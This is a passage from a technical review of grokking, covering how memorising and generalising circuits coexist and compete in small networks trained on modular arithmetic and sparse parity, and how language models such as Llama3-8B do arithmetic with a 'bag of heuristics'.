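During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the ordinary loss curves barely move, but excluded loss rises, so the network's answers to its training examples depend more and more on the rule. The generalising circuit is growing while accuracy on unseen pairs is still poor. Accuracy is probably poor because the memorising circuit still outweighs the generalising one on those pairs, as the leading-digit circuit did at first in the invented example.

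Test loss drops only during cleanup, when the total size of the weights also falls sharply. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which favours the generalising circuit because that circuit solves the task with smaller weights. On their account, training gradually reweights the two circuits and then removes the memorising one. The overlapping-waves picture allows for both steps.

Both measures can only be applied in hindsight, because researchers need the finished network's key frequencies before they can look for them in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Excluded loss also lumps together everything outside the key frequencies, although a network could have several other mechanisms there.

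### Does the rule begin during memorisation?

By these measures, the network does not use its final frequencies in the first 1,400 epochs. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, argues that much of the rule is already in the weights once a network has memorised its training set. He trained networks without attention, with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, on addition modulo 97. He saved one checkpoint when training accuracy first reached 99% and another at the end of training.

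The input weights of most neurons formed a repeating wave across the numbers 0 to 96. The waves were nearly square, switching between a high and a low value, whereas earlier work had found smooth cosines. Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and the positions of its waves, then built a new network with perfect waves in place of the learned weights. The rebuilt networks were substantially accurate on unseen pairs, even when built from checkpoints saved before grokking, when the original networks scored close to zero.

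When 30% of the training labels were wrong, Swaroop's final network got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing, but its rebuilt version got 95.8%. With 10% wrong, the figures were 55% and over 99%. Swaroop ran the same procedure on random weights to check whether the rebuilding itself produced the accuracy, and concluded that it did not.

This places the start of coexistence earlier, but it does not show that the network was using the rule. Rebuilding gives every neuron a clean wave of equal height, which removes irregularities that may have overwhelmed the rule in the original. It tests whether the weights contain the right frequencies and positions, whereas restricted loss tests whether the network's own scores contain a working rule. A network can pass the first test and fail the second. The 95.8% was measured at the end of training in networks that never grokked, so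 it is weak evidence by itself about the order of events in networks that do. It does suggest that the two mechanisms can coexist indefinitely if the training set contains exceptions that only memory can handle.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, instead describe memorisation followed by two periods of generalisation, in which weight decay first prunes leftover noise and then refines the frequencies. In their account, the network memorises through a distorted version of the process that produces the general rule. This fits Swaroop's finding better than it fits a clean separation between memorising and building a circuit.

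### Sparse parity: a small group of neurons takes over

Grokking also occurs on tasks that don't involve angles. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studies it on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, always in the same positions. If those three are −1, +1 and −1, the answer is +1. The network has to learn which positions matter, and knowing one or two of the three values doesn't help predict the answer.

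Merrill and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples. At each stage they looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce all the network's predictions, removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights first. The group was large before the jump in test accuracy, but afterwards it contained only six or eight neurons in each of five runs. Three values of +1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so a network could use one neuron for each. They also worked out a design that needs only six neurons, and speculate that their networks found some variant of these two designs.

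They then followed those few neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons had about the same average norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while the norm of the rest of the network decayed slowly. After the jump, the small group accounted for the network's predictions on the test set, and the remaining neurons became worse at reproducing them.

This looks more like replacement than modular addition does. Merrill and colleagues describe the small group as largely inactive during memorisation and the changeover as a sudden switch. The switch appears abrupt partly because they measure agreement between predictions, which has a threshold, but the norms have no threshold and also change late. The two mechanisms still overlap because the neurons being replaced shrink slowly, but the overlap takes up a much smaller share of the run than the 8,000 epochs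 of circuit formation do in Nanda and colleagues' network.

Merrill and colleagues also found that the early mechanism is "not exactly memorizing". Their transformers trained on modular addition answered unseen pairs with above-chance accuracy well before grokking. This accuracy matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the stored result, such as answering 5 + 8 after seeing 8 + 5. On division, where swapping changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero. So on addition there is a partial rule between pure storage and the full rule, much as children use shortcut counting between counting from one and the min strategy.

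### Several general solutions at once

The finished network may contain more than one general solution. Each of the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found computes the whole sum on its own, and the network adds their scores. Unlike children's strategies, which take turns on different problems, the frequencies all work on the same problem and give the same answer. Judged by their answers, they count as one strategy carried out by several mechanisms in parallel.

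Networks can also differ in how they combine the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. They call the rule described above the clock procedure, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. It requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention weights to prevent this, the network learned a procedure they call the pizza.

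In the pizza procedure, the network places both numbers on the circle and takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The scores for answer *c* under the two procedures are:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

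Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the two numbers. When the numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores shrink towards zero. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. With a modulus of 7 and *k* = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. At *k* = 2, the factor for 5 + 1 is 0.90, so a second frequency can compensate where the first gives a small factor.

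Zhong and colleagues found circles compensating for one another in this way in a trained network. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, the pizza network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. The pizza network also had three further circles, each arranged so that numbers nearly opposite on one of the main circles were close together. These extra circles contributed little to the final predictions and reached only 16.7% accuracy alone. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training to compensate for the main circles and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. If so, the final weights still contain a trace of an older mechanism, but the conjecture is based on the finished network and not on checkpoints.

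Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different blends of fixed and ordinary attention, and the learned algorithm changed from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn the clock. Near the boundary, some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Because this comparison is between separately trained networks, it does not show that any one network moves from pizza to clock during training.

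Later work questions whether the clock and the pizza are two different procedures. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5. In a similar but looser way, each frequency narrows the sum to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in every set.

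In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of trained networks. They found that networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention feed almost identical patterns into their MLP neurons, both with the disc shape of the pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, and they found the disc even in one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. On this account, the finished network has several frequencies but only one kind of procedure. The number of mechanisms a researcher counts depends on whether she compares the steps of the calculation or the more abstract rule they carry out.

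### What determines the final circuit

Random starting weights decide which frequencies a network uses. He and colleagues studied this in a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron begins with a mixture of all 11 distinct frequencies and ends with one. For a simplified version of the network, they prove that the frequency that starts out strongest in a neuron, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others. Different neurons settle on different frequencies, so all 11 coexist in the network as a whole.

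The learning rule, the way training turns errors into weight changes, determines how many neurons carry the general rule for addition. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) tests this on addition modulo 31, measuring a layer of 256 neurons. The paper estimates the effective number of neurons from the size of each neuron's outgoing weights, dividing the square of the sum of these sizes by the sum of their squares. Two neurons with sizes 3 and 1 count as 16/10, or 1.6 neurons, and two equal neurons count as 2. After standard training with backpropagation, the Adam optimiser and weight decay, the network had about 154 effective neurons.

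Sager and colleagues then made one change, rescaling the learning signal before each update so that it was the same size for every neuron in the layer. The effective number rose to 254, although the network still used the same trigonometric rule. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Their explanation is that weight decay shrinks a neuron to almost nothing if its learning signal is weak compared with the others'. When they switched to equal signals after the network had grokked, the rule spread over more neurons while test accuracy stayed above 98%. A generalising circuit can therefore be reorganised without a change in strategy that is visible in the network's answers.

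The standard recipe produces its smaller circuit during the wait before generalisation. When the network first fitted the training set, almost all the neurons took part equally. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the effective number of neurons taking part had fallen to around 60–67% of the layer. When Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on subtraction, the one with the concentrated circuit needed 640 epochs and the one with the spread-out circuit needed 1,540. Most of the difference came from the first network's nearly unused neurons. The spread-out circuit held up better when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

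Two learning rules fitted the training set without reaching the general rule, and their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Feedback alignment sends error signals back through fixed random weights, and sign-SGD keeps only the direction of each weight's change. Sager and colleagues suggest that both rules keep adding weight in directions that don't affect the training answers, where weight decay would otherwise remove it. Power and colleagues' network began to generalise only after about 100,000 steps, so 15,000 epochs may be too short to show that the memorising circuit would have lasted.

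## What sets the balance between memorising and generalising

Nanda and colleagues attributed the end of memorisation in their network to weight decay, which favours the general rule because the rule needs smaller weights. This explanation leaves open how large the advantage is, what changes it, and whether the weaker mechanism must disappear. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into a theory with testable predictions.

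### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits, which raises the probability of the correct answers. Larger logits usually require larger weights, so weight decay limits this growth, and a more efficient circuit ends up stronger.

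Suppose a network contains a generalising circuit G and a memorising circuit M, and its output is their weighted sum. The logit of a possible answer *y* is

logit(*y*) = *w*_G × (G's score for *y*) + *w*_M × (M's score for *y*)

On training examples both circuits favour the right answer, but on unseen examples only G does. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking occurs under three conditions:

1. The network can fit its training examples with either circuit, but only G works on unseen ones.
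2. G is more efficient than M.
3. Training strengthens G more slowly than M.

Varma and colleagues tested whether grokking needs only three conditions: a network can use either a memorising circuit (M) or a generalising one (G), G needs less parameter norm than M for the same output, and G is learned more slowly. In their simulation, each circuit is a fixed table of answers and training adjusts only the weight on each circuit. M needed twice the norm of G for the same output but learned faster. The simulation grokked: G began to grow noticeably at about step 2,500 and then took over from M, while the total norm fell. When they made G less efficient than M, test loss never fell. When the two circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. The three conditions are therefore enough to produce grokking, but the simulation cannot show that real networks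 meet them, because Varma and colleagues wrote both circuits in from the start.

In the theory, the less efficient circuit can either vanish or survive, depending on how a circuit's output grows with its weights. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by *c* multiplies its output by *c* to the power κ. If κ is 1.2, a circuit needs 32% of its squared norm to produce half its output, so two equally efficient circuits that each produce half the output need 63% of the squared norm that one circuit would need alone. If κ is 3, half the output takes 63% of the squared norm, so the two circuits together need 126%.

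Varma and colleagues prove that when all the circuits give the same scores on the training examples, the solution with the lowest loss gives everything to the most efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to

1 / *P*^(2κ/(2 − κ))

where *P* is the norm the circuit needs for a standard output. With κ = 1.2 the exponent is 3, so a memorising circuit that needs twice the norm of the rule keeps one eighth of the rule's weight.

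### The critical dataset size

A general rule needs no extra weights when the training set grows, because it already answers the new examples correctly, whereas a memorising circuit has to store the answer to each one. The numbers in the table are invented. Each stored answer adds 0.5 to the squared norm of the memorising circuit, and the rule always needs a norm of 30. The last column applies the formula above with κ = 1.2.

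| Training examples | Norm needed to memorise | Norm needed for the rule | Rule's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 15 | 30 | 11% |
| 1,800 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 4,050 | 45 | 30 | 77% |
| 7,200 | 60 | 30 | 89% |

Varma and colleagues call the crossover (1,800 examples here) the critical dataset size. They expect a network trained on far fewer examples to keep memorising however long it trains. They also predict that the strength of weight decay does not affect the crossover, because stronger decay raises the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) likens this critical size to the minimum share of the task that the training data must cover, which it measures in a network of about 12,000 parameters.

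### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113, the task for which Nanda and colleagues had found the trigonometric rule. They measured the parameter norm that memorising and the rule each needed to produce a given logit. For memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. For the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those in which the rule accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. For a given logit, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the size of the dataset, while that of the rule-based networks stayed flat. Results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some rule-based ones.

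In the second test, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule perfectly from all 12,769 pairs and continued training them on a small subset of those pairs. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. As predicted, the fall came at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also saw ungrokking on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks.

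Ungrokking shows that a network can lose its general solution. Varma and colleagues only removed training examples, so the network had no new answers to learn, yet it lost a rule that still gave the right answer for every remaining example. This does not show that an old memorising circuit had survived, since the network could have built a new one.

The theory does not predict whether a network near the critical size will contain a mixture of the two circuits or only one. To find out, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six settled at middling accuracy on unseen pairs, which the team calls semi-grokking; the example shown ended at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there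 for 10 million more, and then reached 100%.

Intermediate accuracy could also come from a single partial rule, so the better evidence for a mixture comes from inside the networks. Varma and colleagues split the logits into the part that fits the trigonometric rule and a remainder, which they count as memorisation. In networks retrained on subsets of different sizes, the ratio of the two parts changed smoothly with dataset size and spanned six orders of magnitude. In one ordinary grokking run, both parts grew between steps 200 and 1,500, after training accuracy had reached 100%. By step 1,500 the rule's part was larger, but test loss started to fall only at step 3,500. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their method overstates the rule and understates memorisation, so these step counts may be too early.

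A network's training history also affects whether it memorises or generalises. Networks that had already learned the rule still got about 70% of unseen pairs right after retraining on 800–1,000 pairs, while a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach similar accuracy. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

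### What the efficiency account leaves out

Varma and colleagues say that the biggest limitation of their explanation is its reliance on weight decay, because grokking also occurs without it. They speculate that gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights to lower the loss, has a built-in preference that acts like weak weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay falls but does not stop.

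The account also depends on a gap between the two kinds of circuit. Varma and colleagues say that in modular arithmetic, memorising circuits are quick to learn and inefficient, generalising circuits are slow to learn and efficient, and no circuits fall in between. If there were circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency, they would not expect such a sharp jump in test performance. They mention one small exception in modular addition, a form of memorising that gives a sum and its reversal the same answer. Language models have many more kinds of circuit, each contributing to a different part of the task, so they expect a wide range of speeds and efficiencies there.

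### Training on wrong answers

Wrong training labels can keep both mechanisms in place, as Swaroop's results suggested. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. They used half of all the pairs for training and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the networks learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly.

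Doshi and colleagues measured how regularly each neuron's weights repeat across the numbers 0 to 96. The score is close to 1 if a single frequency describes the weights and about 0.01 if the weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels from its training data, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest scores, accuracy on unseen pairs fell and the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

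The two removals damage different abilities, which is strong evidence that the mechanisms coexist at the end of training and not only during a changeover.

With strong weight decay, the same kind of network generalised first, reaching high accuracy on both sets, and lost its memorised answers afterwards. Its training accuracy suddenly fell from 100% to about 65%. At that point it was giving the true answers to the mislabelled examples, and almost none of the low-scoring neurons remained. With still stronger weight decay, it generalised, but then its weights shrank so far that it lost the rule as well.

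Batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, also made the networks ignore wrong labels, but it did so by reducing the output of the low-scoring neurons rather than removing them. The same architecture can therefore have a memorising mechanism that is active, suppressed or absent, depending on how it is trained, and networks where the mechanism is suppressed or absent give similar answers.

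Doshi and colleagues also report that weight decay lets networks generalise from smaller training sets, whereas Varma and colleagues predict that its strength should not affect the critical size. These claims may be compatible. Doshi and colleagues stopped most runs after 2,000 steps, so networks with weak weight decay may have needed more training time rather than more data. They also included networks with no weight decay, which the theory does not cover.

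The two mechanisms do not always occupy separate neurons. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on modular arithmetic with up to 80% of the labels wrong. By extracting the regular frequencies from inside a network, they recovered nearly perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, although fitting the wrong labels had suppressed the arithmetic rule in the network's own output. They also tried splitting the network into a generalising and a memorising part without using knowledge of the task. The generalising part did better than the whole network but much worse than the frequency method, so they conclude that the rule is spread across neurons. A researcher who looks only for separate groups of neurons may therefore underestimate how much of the rule a network contains.

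### Fixed features first, new features later

A different explanation of grokking does without two competing circuits. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, start from a network's features, the quantities that it computes from an input and combines into an answer. At first, they argue, a network can fit its training examples while barely changing its features. Researchers call this lazy training. In this regime the network's output *f* for an input *x* is approximately

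*f*(*w*, *x*) ≈ *f*(*w*₀, *x*) + ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) · (*w* − *w*₀)

where *w*₀ stands for the starting weights, *w* for the current ones, and ∇*f*(*w*₀, *x*) for how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start. These sensitivities act as fixed features, and training only decides how to combine them. If they suit the task badly, the network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. Later, in what researchers call rich training, the features themselves change, and test loss falls.

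Kumar and colleagues control how lazy a network is by multiplying its output by a constant. With a constant of 100, a weight change one hundredth the size has the same effect on the output, so the network can fit its training examples before its features have changed much. Raising the constant lengthened the delay before generalisation, and lowering it removed the delay. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, a constant of 0.15 nearly eliminated grokking.

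They also trained a small network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its parameter norm rose. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that grokking always comes from a falling norm, although the setting is far from that of Varma and colleagues. The network trained on 90% of the pairs, which left only 53 for testing.

Varma and colleagues describe a memorising circuit that weakens as a separate generalising one strengthens, whereas the lazy-to-rich account of Kumar and colleagues suggests that the network forms the memorising solution during early lazy training and later reworks it. If so, it may be misleading to ask which of two mechanisms survives. The pruning results favour separate mechanisms, but only for networks that have wrong labels to memorise. On clean data the question is harder to settle.

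The two explanations can both be right, because they deal with different parts of the process. Efficiency explains which solution weight decay eventually favours. A late start to feature learning may explain why generalising circuits develop slowly, which Varma and colleagues list among their unsolved puzzles. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two explanations in a mathematical analysis, in which the network quickly gets close to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

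*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) reports that two-layer networks still grok without weight decay, but that the transition is no longer sharp. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that some networks trained without weight decay begin to generalise and then stop, because rounding errors in the softmax function leave many examples with no influence on the weights. A network that keeps its memorised solution may therefore have stalled because of rounding errors rather than because memorising was more efficient.

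Evidence on the role of parameter norm is mixed. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) finds that the grokking delay grows in proportion to the log of the ratio between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions, for both modular addition and modular multiplication. Its sparse-parity networks did not grok, which the paper attributes to the lack of a large gap in norm, but Merrill and colleagues observed grokking on a version of that task. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that norm and grokking are widely correlated but the causal relationship remains unclear.

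### The same reasoning path without the wait

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* whether grokking brings a new mechanism at all. They studied questions that join two facts, such as the year in which Barack's wife was born. A network that answers in steps first finds the name Michelle, then looks up her birth year. The networks were transformers that reuse the same weights in successive layers, trained on 40,000 invented facts. Training included every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question.

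One network had learned its training answers by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct linking name began to appear consistently in its middle layers on questions about those held-out facts, but the network did not reliably turn the name into the right answer until after a million steps. Another network was also trained on two-step questions that used the held-out facts, and within 300,000 steps all its correct answers on the test questions went through the linking name. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokked and non-grokked networks follow the same reasoning path, and that grokking gradually brings more of the memorised facts into that existing path.

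If they are right, some cases of grokking occur because an existing mechanism can use more facts, not because one strategy replaces another or the balance shifts between rivals. However, "the same path" here means that the researchers could read the linking name from the middle layers of both networks, which does not establish that the same weights carry out the computation. We can also infer little from this result about modular addition, where a network has no linking fact to find, and He, Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to transformers that share weights between layers.

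A further experiment shows that the accuracy curve can be misleading. When the extra training questions used the held-out facts only as the second step, accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the correct linking name did not appear in the middle layers. That network later failed to combine new facts with old ones. The networks in which the linking name did appear could combine them only when the new fact came first in the chain.

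### Model size as a race between two timescales

A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data does not necessarily grok. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of different widths on division modulo a prime number, using half of all the pairs. The smallest networks could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the training answers. Networks consistently memorised first and generalised later only beyond a certain size.

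Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured memorisation time as the number of epochs a network needs to fit an equal amount of random data, and generalisation time as the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs of the real task. Both fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls faster. Their fitted formulas are

memorisation time = 2.94 × e^(15.5*f*)

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × *p*^(−0.452) × *P*^(−1.11)

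where *p* is the prime, *P* is the number of parameters, and *f* is the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the training answers would fill. They estimate capacity at about 0.785 bits per parameter. For *p* = 113, the training set has 6,328 pairs and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so storing them all would fill a network of roughly 55,000 parameters. The table applies the formulas to larger networks.

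| Parameters | Capacity filled | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 50% | 7,000 | 240 | Generalises at once |
| 240,000 | 23% | 100 | 100 | Close race |
| 550,000 | 10% | 14 | 40 | Memorises first, then generalises |

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two measured times crossed closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, though grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller. Song and Ye extended their formulas to larger primes. The training set grows with the prime, which slows memorising, and for primes above about 168 the formulas give no size at which memorisation is faster. Consistent grokking became rarer but still occurred in five cases between 173 and 191. It did not occur at 193, 197 or 199.

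Dataset size therefore affects both which circuit is more efficient in the end, as Varma and colleagues argue, and which one a network learns first. When a network learns the rule first, it may never memorise all the answers, so there is no older mechanism to replace. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar race between circuits on a different task.

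Song and Ye's evidence for the race is indirect, because they measured the two times in separate runs. A network learning division may memorise some answers while it learns the rule, and they leave open whether either process speeds up or slows down the other. They also report that the gap between the predicted and observed sizes changes with the training settings, so the formulas must be refitted whenever the settings change. Their tests of deeper networks and of different starting scales were inconclusive.

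## Arithmetic in language models by many partial rules

The networks that learned modular addition were trained on that task alone, whereas a large language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that such a model does arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each of which narrows down the answer a little, rather than by recalling sums it has seen or using a general method. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

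Nikankin and colleagues studied four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt was a bare problem such as "226 − 68 =", with operands (the two numbers to be combined) from 0 to 300. The models store each of these numbers as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one step. The researchers searched for the mechanism using only problems that the model answered correctly.

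### Locating the arithmetic circuit

Nikankin and colleagues searched by activation patching, inserting the output that one attention head or MLP layer gives on a problem such as "21 + 17 =" into the model's run on "226 − 68 =". If that part matters, the probability of 158 should fall and the probability of 38 should rise. They scored the effect as

effect = ½ × [(*P**(*r*′) − *P*(*r*′)) / *P*(*r*′) + (*P*(*r*) − *P**(*r*)) / *P**(*r*)]

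where *r* is the right answer, *r*′ is the answer to the other problem, and *P* and *P** are the probabilities before and after patching. Suppose that patching a layer cuts the probability of 158 from 80% to 40% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 3%. The effect is then ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

In Llama3-8B, very few attention heads had a large effect. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 were needed for multiplication. Three heads are used in all four operations, and each copies one part of the problem (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the final position in the prompt. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the network's activations, which worked only at the final position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

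They then replaced the output of each component outside this circuit with its average over many problems. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit. Within the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one.

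### What the neurons respond to

An MLP neuron's output weights determine which tokens' logits it raises when it is active. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of operands and checked which numbers' logits its output weights raise. Many neurons showed patterns that a person can recognise.

| Type of rule | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
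| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Operands that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The digits match a template | Results with 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | 68 − 68 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers | 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

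Some of these neurons raise the logits of the matching results directly. Others respond to only one operand, and their output weights often don't favour sensible answers. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons supply information to later layers.

They automated the sorting. For each rule, they listed the problems that fit it and compared this list with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules about results, they also considered how much the neuron raised the correct answer's logit. If at least 60% of the two lists matched, they gave the neuron that label, and a neuron could receive several labels. This procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

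The 91% may include some neurons that match a rule by accident, because the list of rules is long, with overlapping ranges, remainders for 11 different divisors and many digit templates. A template that fixes all three digits covers only one number, so a neuron that matches it is hard to tell apart from one that stores an answer. The labels show that most of the important neurons have a regular pattern, but they don't prove that the pattern describes what each neuron does in the computation.

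### How several neurons settle one sum

One example is 187 + 67 = 254. Llama3-8B has a neuron that promotes the numbers 250 to 259 most strongly. The other three neurons in the table are invented but follow the types of rule that Nikankin and colleagues found. Each of the four adds 1 to the logit of every number it promotes.

| Possible answer | Favours 250–259 | Favours 240–270 | Favours even numbers | Favours numbers ending in 4 or 9 | Total |
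|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 244 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 154 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each of the four neurons also promotes other numbers, but 254 is the only one they all promote. Numbers ending in 4 or 9 are those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. An earlier neuron in Llama3-8B could help select them, because it responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2. Both 187 and 67 do, and their remainders add up to 4.

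The effect of removing a neuron depends on which one it is. Without the 240–270 neuron, 254 still wins by 3 to 2, because the 250–259 neuron covers part of the same range. Without the even-number neuron, 254 and 259 tie at 3. The real model has more of this overlap because hundreds of neurons affect each answer, and they do so with different strengths.

### Removing neurons by rule

To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues ablated (switched off) all the neurons labeled with a given rule. They then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not, all of which the model had answered correctly before the ablation. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the problems that fit. The average fall was 29 points, from about 95%. They say it was not larger because other rules still support the right answer and some neurons are inactive on problems that fit their rule.

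In a second test, they started from each problem, worked out which rules it fits, and switched off the neurons that best match those rules. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules the problem does not fit. Switching off the matching neurons did far more damage, in small and large models alike. This shows that the operands and the answer are enough to predict which neurons a problem depends on. The test is weaker evidence that the labels are the best description of the neurons, because the sorting procedure favours neurons that promote the correct answer on those problems, and removing such neurons should hurt however they are labelled.

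Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*) repeated the search in Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They wrote each problem as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. The smallest model got 21% of multiplications right as symbols and 73% as code. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Switching off these shared neurons sharply reduced performance, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

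Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. But the shared neurons lie in the later layers, so the copied activations may already contain the answer from the successful run. Only 54% of the shared neurons for addition, and 20–25% for the other operations, had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

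### The rules during training

To find out whether another method came first, Nikankin and colleagues examined public training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They started at step 23,000, the earliest point at which they found good arithmetic performance, and checked every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

**When do the final rules appear?** Of all the neurons labelled in the finished model, some already had the same label at early checkpoints, and this share rose gradually through training.

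**Do early rules persist?** At each checkpoint, some neurons had labels that they would not have in the finished model. Nikankin and colleagues ran each checkpoint's circuit with all its labelled neurons, then with only those it shared with the finished model. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the labelled neurons' contribution on average. Nikankin and colleagues say that the others slowly became vestigial.

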